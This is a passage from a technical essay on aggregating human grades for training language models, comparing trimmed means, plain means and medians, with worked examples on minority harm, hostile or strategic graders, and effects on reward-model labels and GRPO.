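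On a scale of length L, the gap also cannot exceed αL. It equals αL when a share α of people give the lowest grade and everyone else gives the highest. If a share ε of the grades are bad, they can bias the plain mean by at most εL. A developer who expects that share and trims at least as much therefore accepts a possible error of at least εL even when every grade is honest. The two worst cases may not be equally likely, so this comparison doesn't settle whether to trim.

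### A reversal

Suppose output A gets a 7 from 90% of people and a 0 from the other 10%, while output B gets 6.5 from everyone. Each person's grade honestly reports how good the output is for them.

A's mean grade is 6.3 and B's is 6.5, so B is better on average. Trimming 10% from each end of A's grades removes all the zeros and an equal number of 7s, which leaves a mean of 7.0. B's trimmed mean is still 6.5, so A now ranks first.

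The standard deviation of A's grades is 7 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the shift is 1.05. The actual shift is 0.7, which equals the sharper limit of σ/3, so no distribution with the same standard deviation could shift further under a 10% trim.

The problem is less visible with small panels, because a random panel sometimes contains more zeros than the rule can drop, and the remaining zeros lower the average. The table gives results for graders drawn at random from the people affected.

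| Graders per output | Average trimmed mean of A | Panels that rank A above B, plain mean | Panels that rank A above B, 10% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.69 | 35% | 74% |
| 100 | 6.90 | 21% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 6.97 | about 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Adding graders makes this mistake less common under the plain mean but more common under the trimmed mean. A developer who responds to doubts about the reward by hiring a larger panel would therefore get a more reliable estimate of the trimmed mean, which would still differ from welfare.

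GRPO's rescaling then hides how close the two outputs were in reward. If half of a group of outputs resemble A and half resemble B, the plain mean gives rescaled rewards of −1 for A and +1 for B. The trimmed mean reverses the signs, so training favors A as strongly as it would have favored B.

### What training does with grades that do not count

Training pushes a policy (the model whose outputs the reward scores) toward outputs that raise the reward. Once a person's grade is below the lower cut-off, making the output worse for that person doesn't lower the reward further. Harming a share of people no larger than α has no effect on the reward if everyone else gives the same grade, and lowers it only a little if the other grades vary, because the harmed people's grades are dropped in place of other low grades, which then count toward the mean. The reward therefore does little or nothing to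 discourage severe harm to a small group, and an output that causes such harm can earn a higher reward by benefiting the majority even slightly.

The reward also depends on how an output distributes a given loss. Take three outputs that would each deserve a 7 from everyone except for some flaw:

- The flaw costs everyone 0.7 points. The 10% trimmed mean is 6.3.
- The flaw costs a fifth of people 3.5 points each. The trimmed mean is 6.56.
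- The flaw costs a tenth of people all 7 points. The trimmed mean is 7.0.

Welfare is 6.3 in every case, but the reward is higher when the loss is concentrated on fewer people. Above the threshold, the reward does fall as more people are harmed, and for a while it falls faster than the mean. But an output that gives most people a 7 and the rest a 0 has lower welfare than B once it harms more than 7.1% of people, while its trimmed mean stays above B's until it harms more than 15.7%.

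Over many prompts, it matters whether the same people lose each time. If answers to cooking questions keep omitting allergy warnings, people with allergies bear the whole loss. If a different tenth of users loses on each prompt, a typical user gets a 7 nine times out of ten and a 0 once, for an average of 6.3. Every user would then be better off with outputs like B, assuming that grades add up across prompts. In that case, the reversal can't be defended as favoring the majority over a minority, because the majority is worse off too.

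Trimming also hides large benefits to a few people. Suppose someone asks about a headache, and one answer adds a paragraph on the symptoms of a rare emergency. Nine readers in ten find it slightly cluttered and give it a 6, while the tenth recognises the symptoms and gives it a 10. The answer's mean grade is 6.4, and its 10% trimmed mean is 6.0. A shorter answer that everyone grades 6.2 produces less welfare but gets a higher reward. The mean probably understates the benefit too, because a scale that stops at 10 can't reflect the value of saving someone's life.

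People do not always grade an output only by how it affects them. Stanford's chapter on aggregation calls a preference "nosy" if it concerns what happens to others, such as the wish that other people not see bomb-making instructions. Similarly, a grader without an allergy may still mark down a recipe that could poison someone. Harm to a minority then lowers the grades the majority gives, and trimming can't remove that effect. This protection works only for harms that other graders notice and care about, so it would be unwise to rely on it for harms that only the people who suffer them can see.

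### Two explanations for the same grades

The reversal depended on A's zeros being honest ratings. If A instead suits everybody and attackers planted the zeros, then the mean of the honest ratings is 7.0, A is better than B, and the trimmed mean is exactly right.

The grades alone don't show which account is true, because both produce nine 7s for every 0. Any rule that takes only the grades as input must return the same number in both cases, but the correct number is 6.3 in one and 7.0 in the other. The best compromise, 6.65, is wrong by 0.35 either way. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Neither a larger panel nor a better formula solves it, because the grades can't distinguish the two accounts even in principle.

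This is a bounded-scale version of the argument behind the unavoidable error of order σ√ε in Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem. If a share ε of people give grades d points below everyone else, the two explanations differ by εd. The standard deviation of the grades is d√(ε(1 − ε)), so the difference equals σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), which is almost σ√ε for small ε. The difference is also the largest gap between T and μ that trimming a share ε can cause, because trimming shifts the mean most when the honest grades look most like an attack.

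Oliveira and colleagues prove that when an adversary may alter a share ε of the sample, the ordinary trimmed mean's worst-case error over all honest distributions is within a constant factor of the best any estimator can achieve. An error of 0.7 on an output like A is consistent with this result, because every other rule must also be wrong by a comparable amount on some population. The result therefore does not establish that trimming is the better choice for the population a developer actually has.

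A developer needs information from outside the grades to decide between the two explanations. The zeros might come from accounts opened on the same day, which suggests an attack, or from people who all report the same allergy. Asking the graders for their reasons would also help, though attackers can invent them.

### When the mean grade is welfare

The comparison so far has treated the plain mean as the correct standard, and so does much recent theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, measures the failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by "distortion", the ratio of the best average utility users could have had to the average utility the trained policy gives them. RLHF is the family of methods that train models on people's judgements.

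*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a slightly more general standard, taken from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in which welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities and the weights are the same for every output. The plain mean meets this standard because everyone's weight is always 1/n. Under trimming, the people whom A harms have no weight in A's score, but they may have more than 1/n in another output's score. Trimming treats graders equally in that it ignores their names, but a person's weight changes from output to output and is zero when they are among the people an output harms most.

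Zheng and colleagues found another case of shifting weights. They asked AI judges to score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, and rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that left its content unchanged. When one judge had to state how much weight it gave each traveller, the weights drifted from version to version. In groups of eight, the drift moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the typical spread of scores, and by 38% in the worst twentieth of cases. The drift mattered most when a plan suited some travellers much better than others, because changing the weights has no effect when everyone agrees. The bound on trimming includes σ for the same reason. Repeated scoring can average out at least some of the judge's drift, but not the effect of trimming, which removes weight from the same people every time.

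The plain mean equals welfare only if grades are comparable between people. Suppose two graders feel equally strongly about every output, but one uses the whole scale from 0 to 10 and the other stays between 4 and 6. The first then has five times as much influence on differences between outputs. Trimming reduces the influence of people who habitually use the ends of the scale, which is an advantage if extreme grades reflect how people use the scale more than how much the output matters to them. But trimming removes extreme grades whatever their cause, including those from people who usually grade moderately.

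Graders may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The average of their three grades does not measure any of these qualities. Repeating the question doesn't expose the problem, because each annotator may apply their own meaning consistently.

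The graders must also represent the people affected. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people recruited online each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants gave lower ones. These traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variance, compared with 27% for the content of the requests, though most of the variation in such a design lies between requests anyway. A panel's make-up therefore has a modest, systematic effect on its average rating.

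Under-representing a small group among graders can do as much damage as trimming. If the people whom A harms make up 10% of users but only 2% of graders, the plain mean of A is 6.86, and A beats B without any trimming. With the mean, a developer who knows both shares can correct this by giving the harmed group's grades five times the weight. A 10% trim removes those grades, so they can't be reweighted afterward.

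Finally, a grade must express a real preference. Stanford's chapter lists fatigue, context and strategy among the reasons why observed choices can differ from what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on an older finding from survey research that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a data set of conversations that people scored from 1 to 100, they found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In the PluriHarms data, another annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Among ratings of prompt pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points, though there were only three pairs and a reader might dispute whether the wording changed the meaning. Even so, probably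 not every 0 or 100 in such data reflects a strong view about the output.

### An experiment in removing graders

A developer can try to remove any grades that don't express preferences by using a test that doesn't depend on how extreme the grades are. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with the PluriHarms ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the variance expected if the same annotator's ratings had been grouped at random. A low ratio meant that the annotator gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, which the researchers took as evidence of a stable attitude.

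Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others did. The correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average harm rating as well as reducing noise.

The researchers report that this filter changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix gives smaller numbers for a simulation with five annotators per prompt and a threshold of 50, in which 17 verdicts changed when only consistent annotators voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent ones did. With 150 prompts, 17 changes are 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons. Even 11.3% is a considerable effect for a choice that developers often treat as routine data cleaning.

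This filter removes inconsistent annotators, so its effect is little evidence about the effect of trimming. An annotator who gives every prompt about harm to children a 100 is consistent on that theme, so the filter keeps her, but trimming drops her ratings whenever they are among the highest. Someone who wavers between 30 and 70 on every theme fails the consistency test, but their ratings may never be extreme enough to trim. With yes/no verdicts, the filter can flip a majority, but symmetric trimming cannot, because it removes the same number of votes from each end.

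It is also unclear whether the filter made the verdicts better. PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests by design, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them will show a high variance within a theme and can look unstable by the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model trained on the remaining data. Their result does show that annotators whom a quality check would remove can give systematically different ratings from those it would keep, perhaps because they hold different views. The same could be true of graders whose grades are trimmed, so a developer who trims should check whose grades the rule drops.

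### When disagreement is mostly error

The case for trimming is strongest when an output, such as a proof, has one correct grade. If the graders' errors are symmetric around that grade, T and μ both equal it, and the choice between them depends only on precision and protection against bad grades.

The case for trimming is clearer when errors are one-sided. Suppose an answer deserves a 9, and a tenth of the graders ignore it and pick numbers uniformly between 0 and 10. Most of these numbers fall below 9 because most of the scale does. The mean drops to 8.6, while a 10% trim returns exactly 9. If inattention were equally common for every output, the plain mean would still correctly rank outputs that deserve different grades. But graders are more likely to lose attention on long or technical answers, so the plain mean penalises those answers for the graders' lapses.

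There is also some evidence from real data. Oliveira and colleagues cite Stigler's 1977 comparison of robust estimators, in which the 10% trimmed mean was often among the very best. Rocke and colleagues (1982) did not fully confirm the ranking but still found that trimming performed well. Stigler's data were historical measurements of physical quantities that have a correct value, such as the speed of light.

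Trimming can make sense even if a developer isn't certain that disagreement is error. In the choice between A and B, let p be the probability that A's zeros are spurious. The expected quality of A is then 6.3 + 0.7p, which exceeds B's 6.5 when p is above 2/7, or about 29%. That condition is easy to meet when an output's worst grades typically come from parser failures, but 29% would be a lot to assume without checking if the output could hurt a recognisable group of users.

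The developer can also make error the more likely explanation for an outlying grade by asking graders to judge how good an answer is for users in general, rather than for themselves, so that they all estimate the same quantity. But graders still have to know enough to estimate it. Suppose ten people grade an answer about medication, and only one of them, a pharmacist, notices that the dose is ten times too high. She gives the answer a 0 and the others give it a 7. The nine are wrong, but trimming discards her grade, and the trimmed mean is 7.0.

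## What happens when graders choose their grades to sway the result

The calculations so far assume that graders give the same grades whatever rule combines them. A strong theorem supports trimming for a panel of honest graders with a limited share of hostile ones, but it doesn't cover graders who choose their grades to influence the reward.

### Hostile graders in an honest panel

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) study panels that vote yes or no on a question with a true answer, such as whether a proof is valid. The honest graders are all equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. The hostile graders, a share ε of the panel, know the true answer and the honest votes, and they can coordinate. The developer sees only the number of yes votes and turns it into a forecast between 0 and 1. Under L1 loss, the penalty is the distance between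 the forecast and the true answer, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

Guo and Kong compare the developer's expected loss with that of an ideal observer who sees the honest votes separately and knows how the errors are correlated. They call the difference regret and look for the rule whose worst-case regret is smallest. If k graders are hostile, and k is not too large, the best rule is the trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest votes.

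Suppose twenty graders vote, two of them are hostile, and the honest ones are right 80% of the time. If the proof is valid, the honest graders cast 14.4 yes votes on average and the hostile pair votes no. Trimming two votes at each end leaves an average forecast of at least (14.4 − 2)/16 = 0.775, so the expected loss is at most 0.225. Without hostile graders, the plain mean would have an expected loss of 0.2.

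No other rule can guarantee less than 0.225. The honest graders' errors may be correlated so that either all eighteen or only two of them vote yes when the proof is valid, and either none or sixteen do when it is invalid. The hostile pair always votes for the wrong answer, so the developer sees a total of either 18 or 2 yes votes. If half of all proofs are valid, each total indicates the right answer 77.5% of the time, and no forecast can do better. The ideal observer sees 18, 2, 0 or 16 honest yes votes and always knows the answer.

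The limit on hostile graders depends on how accurate the honest ones are. If they are right with probability c on valid and invalid proofs alike, and both kinds are equally common, the worst-case regret of the trimmed mean is

(1 − ε)(1 − c)/(1 − 2ε)

and the theorem holds for ε up to 1 − 1/(2c). That is 37.5% for graders who are right 80% of the time, but only 17% for graders who are right 60% of the time. At the limit the regret reaches one half, which the developer could also get by ignoring the panel and always answering yes. Beyond it, a constant answer is the best rule.

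The developer also has to know k. In the example, the worst-case regret is 0.28 for the plain mean and about 0.257 for a rule that trims four votes at each end, so trimming too much does less harm here than not trimming. Guo and Kong state that regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in k. But their printed formula for this can't be right when the rule trims too little, because it gives the plain mean a lower regret than the rule they prove optimal.

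Under L2 loss, which squares the distance to the truth, the trimmed mean is no longer optimal. The best rule still ignores differences among the lowest and highest vote counts, but its forecasts never reach 0 or 1. In the example they run from 0.225 to 0.775, because a developer who sees 18 yes votes can't be more than 77.5% sure. The developer must know how accurate the graders are to compute these end points. Without that knowledge, no rule improves on a constant forecast in the worst case.

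The result also depends on graders casting yes/no votes. If they report probabilities instead, a single hostile grader can make the panel useless. Suppose the true answer is yes. One grader knows this and reports 100%, a hostile grader reports 0%, and the rest know nothing and report 50%. If the true answer were no, the informed and hostile graders would swap reports, and the developer would see the same set of numbers. The developer's best forecast is therefore 50%, however large the panel is.

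Those are worst cases. Guo and Kong also ran a milder test, in which they trained 100 image classifiers and added adversarial ones that always contradicted the majority. A randomised trimmed mean and a simple majority vote were each right about 96% of the time.

### Why honesty is safe under the median

A panel can also produce misleading grades without any hostile members. Suppose each grader has an ideal value for the panel's score and likes the result less the further it is from that value in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) recounts that Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that graders with these preferences have a dominant strategy under the median rule, which is to report their ideal. No other report does better, whatever the other graders do.

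Suppose five graders want the result to be 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they all report the grades they want, the median is 6. The grader who wants 7 would like a higher result, but her grade is already above the median, so raising it doesn't change the median. Lowering it below 6 would move the median down, further from 7. The same reasoning applies to every grader, whatever the others report.

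Under the Olympic mean, which drops one grade at each end, the result is again 6 if everyone is honest. But the rule keeps the 7, so the grader who gave it can gain by exaggerating. If she gives a 9 instead, the kept grades are 5, 6 and 9, and the result rises to 6.67.

The grader who wants 5 can respond by giving a 3, which brings the result back to 6. He can't lower it further alone, since the rule would drop any grade below his colleague's 3. But if both of them give a 0, the rule keeps one of the zeros and the result falls to 5, which both prefer to 6. The two graders at the top then do better by giving 10s, which raises the result to 5.33. Finally, the middle grader can restore her ideal of 6 by giving an 8. The result is the same as at the start, but the grades are now 0, 0, 8, 10 and 10, and none of them is honest.

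### The trimmed mean as a game

Louis and colleagues analyse this contest in general. An odd number n of players, each with a known ideal between 0 and 1, report numbers in that interval. The rule drops the g lowest and g highest reports and averages the rest.

The usual concept, Nash equilibrium, requires only that no grader can gain by changing their report alone. This rules out almost no outcomes here. If all five graders report 0.9 under the Olympic mean, the rule drops any single report that differs, so 0.9 is an equilibrium even if everyone wants the result to be 0.2. The paper therefore uses strong equilibrium, in which no group of graders can all gain by changing their reports together.

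With this requirement, each rule has exactly one equilibrium result. It is the median of 2n − 1 numbers, namely the n ideals and n − 1 fixed values, known as phantom voters:

κ(j) = (j − g)/(n − 2g), for j = 1, …, n − 1

Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The phantom κ(j) is the result when j players report 1 and the rest report 0. With five players, the phantoms κ(1) to κ(4) are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the mean; 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under the Olympic mean; and 0, 0, 1 and 1 under the median.

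The phantoms appear because players end up reporting extremes. Players whose ideals lie below the result want it lower, so if any of them reported more than 0, they could all move to 0 together and pull it down. Players whose ideals lie above the result move to 1 for the same reason. A player can settle on a report between 0 and 1 only if the result already equals her ideal. This holds at every level of trimming except the median, under which players gain nothing by exaggerating.

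Louis and colleagues work through an example with ideals of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85.

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Equilibrium reports | Equilibrium result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 |
| Olympic mean | 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25, 1, 1 | 0.25 |

Under the first two rules, the reports show only which side of the result each player is on. The extreme reports are harmless under the median, where honest reporting by everyone would also be an equilibrium.

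When graders are honest, more trimming can move the result in either direction. With ideals of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1, the honest results are 0.332 under the mean, 0.22 under the Olympic mean and 0.3 under the median. In equilibrium, more trimming never moves the result away from the median ideal or towards the centre of the scale. The equilibrium results for the same ideals are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, respectively. A developer who trims to get more moderate scores from strategic graders would therefore get more extreme ones.

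This also weakens the case for the plain mean. In the earlier example, an output is worth a 7 to nine people in ten and a 0 to the tenth. If the nine want the score to be 7 and each gives about 7.8, the plain mean rises from 6.3 to 7.0. The tenth has already given the lowest grade, so they can't bring the mean back down. The harmed minority then has no effect on the score, just as it has none under the 10% trimmed mean when everyone is honest.

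### What students did in the laboratory

To test the theory, Louis and colleagues recruited 135 students at the University of Cyprus and assigned 45 to each of three rules: mean, Olympic mean and median. The students played in groups of five for up to 80 rounds, with new groups each round. Each group chose a number from 1 to 100, and a player earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and her ideal number. Players knew one another's ideals, saw one another's votes in real time and could revise their own until the round ended, after a little over 20 seconds. Ten randomly chosen rounds counted for payment.

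| Average distance, in points | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between a vote and the voter's own ideal | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |
| Between the result and the equilibrium result | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Between the result and the honest result | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Between the result and the average ideal | 8.45 | 8.21 | 11.24 |
| Between the result and the centre of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |

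Light trimming barely reduced misreporting, from 20.28 to 19.53, and the difference is not statistically significant. Under both the mean and the lightly trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. The median did reduce misreporting, mainly because players with the middle ideal voted an average of only 2.78 points away from their ideal. Players with the lowest or highest ideal misreported about as much under the median (18.60) as under the mean (18.68), perhaps because their votes rarely affected the result.

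The results moved away from the centre of the scale as trimming increased, as the theory predicts. The size of that movement is weak evidence about ordinary panels, because the researchers deliberately chose sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results.

The fourth row, which gives the distance from the average ideal, matters most to a developer who wants to know that average. Under the plain mean, honest votes would have made this distance zero, but with strategic votes it was 8.45. The Olympic mean's distance was no larger. The median produced the most honest votes but was furthest from the average ideal, because it estimates a different quantity.

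The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the players' average payoff but lowers the payoff of the worst-off player. The average rises partly because of how the game defines payoffs. A player loses one point for each point of distance between the result and their ideal, and the median ideal has the smallest total distance to all the ideals, so a rule that moves the result towards the median ideal raises the average payoff.

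### How far the game resembles grading

The model assumes complete information, but annotators who work alone don't know what the rest of the panel thinks, so they can't calculate an equilibrium and would find it hard to coordinate. They can still guess that a more extreme grade won't move the result away from what they want. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies players who have only private information, but under a plain average rather than a trimmed mean.

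The players also each have their own ideal result, and no ideal is more correct than another. But graders who check a proof mostly want the panel to get it right, so they have less reason to exaggerate.

A third assumption is that a grader wants the panel's score to be close to the grade she thinks the output deserves. Without it, Moulin's theorem doesn't guarantee that honest grading is her best strategy. In training, she may instead want the model to write more answers like A and fewer like B. Her ideal score is then 10 for A and 0 for B, even if she thinks they deserve a 7 and a 5. Giving those grades is her best strategy under the median too, and if every grader gives her preferred answer a 10 and the other a 0, the median becomes a majority vote between the two answers.

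Finally, players in the game care only about the result. Real graders may also care about their reputation, and a visibly discarded grade can be embarrassing. Krumer and colleagues found a setting where this could matter. In freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the score was the mean of five judges' scores. The sport's governing body then switched to panels of six or occasionally seven judges, dropped the highest and lowest scores, and marked the dropped scores in the published results.

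The researchers compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Under the plain mean, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. Under trimming, this bias was 0.125 points, which is not significantly different from zero. But the fall of 0.24 points, with a standard error of 0.168, isn't significant either, so the data are also compatible with no change. The bias fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468.

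Trimming may not have caused the whole fall. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the sixth judge could account for a reduction of at most 20%, but they observed 66%. The sport also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores a season or so later, which gave judges another reason to keep their scores close together. The results modestly support the idea that trimming can discourage favouritism when everyone can see whose scores the rule drops, a pressure that annotators don't face when their individual grades aren't on public view.

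The evidence from simulations and financial benchmarks is more limited. *Combining expert judgment* (Lior and Hurley, 2002) compared trimming rules in computer simulations that, according to Louis and colleagues, assumed strategic voting occurs with some probability. Such simulations can show how well a rule limits the effect of exaggerated votes, but not whether the rule causes people to exaggerate.

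The International Organization of Securities Commissions recommended trimmed means in 2013 because they reduce "the individual incentive to try to manipulate". In 2017, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam examined this claim for LIBOR by recalculating the rate without trimming, and concluded that an untrimmed mean would have allowed more manipulation. But Krumer and colleagues point out that the banks always submitted their rates under trimming and might have behaved differently without it.

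Still, the arithmetic supports IOSCO's claim for a bank that acts alone. Suppose sixteen banks submit rates spaced one hundredth of a percentage point apart, and the rule drops the four lowest and four highest. If the lowest bank moves to the top, the benchmark rises by one hundredth of a point, however high that bank's new rate is. But if the four lowest banks move to the top together, it rises by four hundredths. Trimming therefore limits what one bank can gain, but the bank still has an incentive to misreport, and banks have a reason to collude.

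### Graders who care about the trained model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models people who want to influence the trained policy instead of a score. Each of k labellers compares pairs of answers, choosing between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. A labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d measurable features, such as the answer's length or how cautious it is, and each labeller has their own weights. A strategic labeller answers the comparisons as if they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across labellers.

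One of their examples has two labellers. The first cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers compare the answers honestly, A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer trains the model to write A, and the first labeller gets 0.5. If she pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer trains the model to write B. She then gets 0.75 and the other labeller gets nothing.

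A single labeller can do much more damage by exploiting a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the largest weight a labeller can express is 9. The tenth wants a slight change of tone. If answers with that tone also use many bullet points, he can claim a weight of 9 for bullet points, which equals the other nine's combined weight for accuracy. The developer may then choose inaccurate answers full of bullet points, while the tenth labeller gains only a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that maximises the reported total can lose nearly all the achievable welfare in this way.

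Making the method strategyproof doesn't solve the problem in general. The authors show that any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a policy with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Their proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or never chooses among more than two options.

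Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose a rule follows labeller 1, whose favourite answer is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to everybody. With ten labellers, the rule gives up about nine tenths of the possible welfare. A rule that considers only two answers may have to choose between two that are nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing at random among such rules doesn't avoid the bound. Moulin's theorem is consistent with this because it covers only single-peaked preferences along one scale, while the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows any ranking of the options.

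To get around the bound, the authors restrict the problem and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

1. For each labeller, find the feature weights that make that labeller's comparisons most likely.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set that very probably contains the weights the labeller reported. It shrinks as the labeller compares more pairs.
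3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Do this for every combination of weights from the confidence sets, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward over that set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step, the pessimistic one, keeps the developer from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data about it are poor.

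The main restriction is that a policy must be able to set the average level of each feature independently. With exact estimates, the best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. A separate majority vote therefore decides between "more" and "less" of each feature, and a labeller can't gain by lying. The first example above violates the restriction, because the model can provide more of feature 1 only by giving up feature 2. The restriction is demanding, since real answers often involve such tradeoffs, for instance between being brief and being complete.

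A trimmed mean of the weights would not have the same protection. Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of −4, −2.5, 1, 1 and 2. The Olympic mean is −0.17, so the model would avoid the feature. If one of the labellers with a weight of 1 claims 9 instead, the Olympic mean becomes +0.17, so the model would seek the feature. The median is 1 in both cases.

The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median and give someone a reason to lie. The most that a labeller can gain is proportional to

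κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where n is the number of pairs each labeller compares and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient κ measures how well that labeller's pairs reveal the value of every possible policy. It is large if a policy could make heavy use of a feature that hardly varies in the pairs. Most guarantees in this field need good coverage only of the best policy, but a lie can steer training towards any policy, so this one needs all of them. Labellers can't worsen the coverage themselves, since the developer chooses the pairs. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain if coverage stays the same.

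Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how much welfare the resulting policy loses. One part of the bound grows with k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many labellers, each must make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this part constant. The other part shrinks as the number of labellers grows, and from this they conclude that the policy converges to the best one. Their proof relies on a lemma that the median of the labellers' weights approaches the mean as labellers are added.

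This fails when the distribution is skewed, as does the match between a trimmed mean and welfare. If 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of 0.2 and 40% give it −0.8, the median is 0.2 and the mean is −0.2. However many labellers join, the algorithm then makes the model use the feature as much as possible, although average welfare would be higher if the model avoided it.

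## Where trimming enters the training of a model

A developer can trim the ratings used as labels for a reward model or those used as the reward in reinforcement learning. A third option comes from the theory of Q-learning, where an algorithm trims a history of rewards instead of a panel's grades. Comparisons between two outputs contain no grades to trim, so they need a different method.

| Where | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
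|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for a reward model | Several grades per output | One trimmed label per output, which the model learns to predict | The model averages in the labels from panels with too many bad grades |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | A panel's grades for each output in a group | A trimmed score, rescaled against the group | Scores tie, or rescaling enlarges an error that survived trimming |
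| Reward history | All past rewards for one action in one situation | An estimate of that action's average reward | Language models rarely write the same answer twice |
| Pairwise preferences | A choice between two outputs | A reward model that limits the pull of each choice | Unusual but honest choices look like errors |

### Trimmed labels for a reward model

With a panel of five, the developer can use the Olympic mean as the label for each output. A reward model fitted to these labels by least squares then averages them over similar outputs without further trimming, so it doesn't give the population trimmed mean, even with unlimited data.

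Output A from the earlier example gets a 7 from 90% of people and a 0 from the rest. Trimming 20% from each end of the whole population gives 7. A random panel of five contains at most one zero 91.9% of the time, which also gives a label of 7. But 7.3% of panels contain two zeros and produce a label of 4.67, and a few contain more. The average label is 6.79, and a reward model that sees many outputs like A learns to predict that average. If the zeros are honest, 6.79 is too high, since welfare is 6.3. If attackers planted them, 6.79 is 0.21 too low, and collecting more labels doesn't correct the error.

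The same calculation works for any distribution of grades. In a panel of five, a grade at rank t in the population is the lowest if the other four are all above it, which has probability (1 − t)⁴, and the highest with probability t⁴. Otherwise the rule keeps it, with a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/5. Relative to the plain mean, its average weight is therefore

w(t) = (5/3) × (1 − t⁴ − (1 − t)⁴)

The population rule gives a weight of 5/3 to every rank between 0.2 and 0.8 and no weight to the others. The panel version's weight rises smoothly from 0 at the ends to 1.46 in the middle. This version gives the lowest tenth of grades 3% of the total weight, compared with 10% under the plain mean. If the distribution is symmetric, the population rule, the panel version and the plain mean all give the same result.

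Panel size also affects the trimmed mean. If the rule drops one grade at each end, the average label for A is 6.80 with three graders, 6.79 with five and 6.69 with ten, while the plain mean averages 6.3 in every case. A data set with panels of different sizes therefore contains labels that differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

### A trimmed score as the reward

A developer who skips the reward model can use each output's trimmed score directly as the reward in GRPO, where only differences within a group affect training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with whether carrying out the trace succeeds. It proves that if the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, that score adds nothing to their ranking.

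Trimming makes equal scores more common. Five yes/no votes can produce six different means, but only four Olympic means and two medians. Suppose 95% of graders would approve each of four answers in a group of eight, and 85% would approve each of the other four. With five graders per answer, all eight answers get the same mean in 1.4% of groups and the same Olympic mean in 44%. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose scores are all equal.

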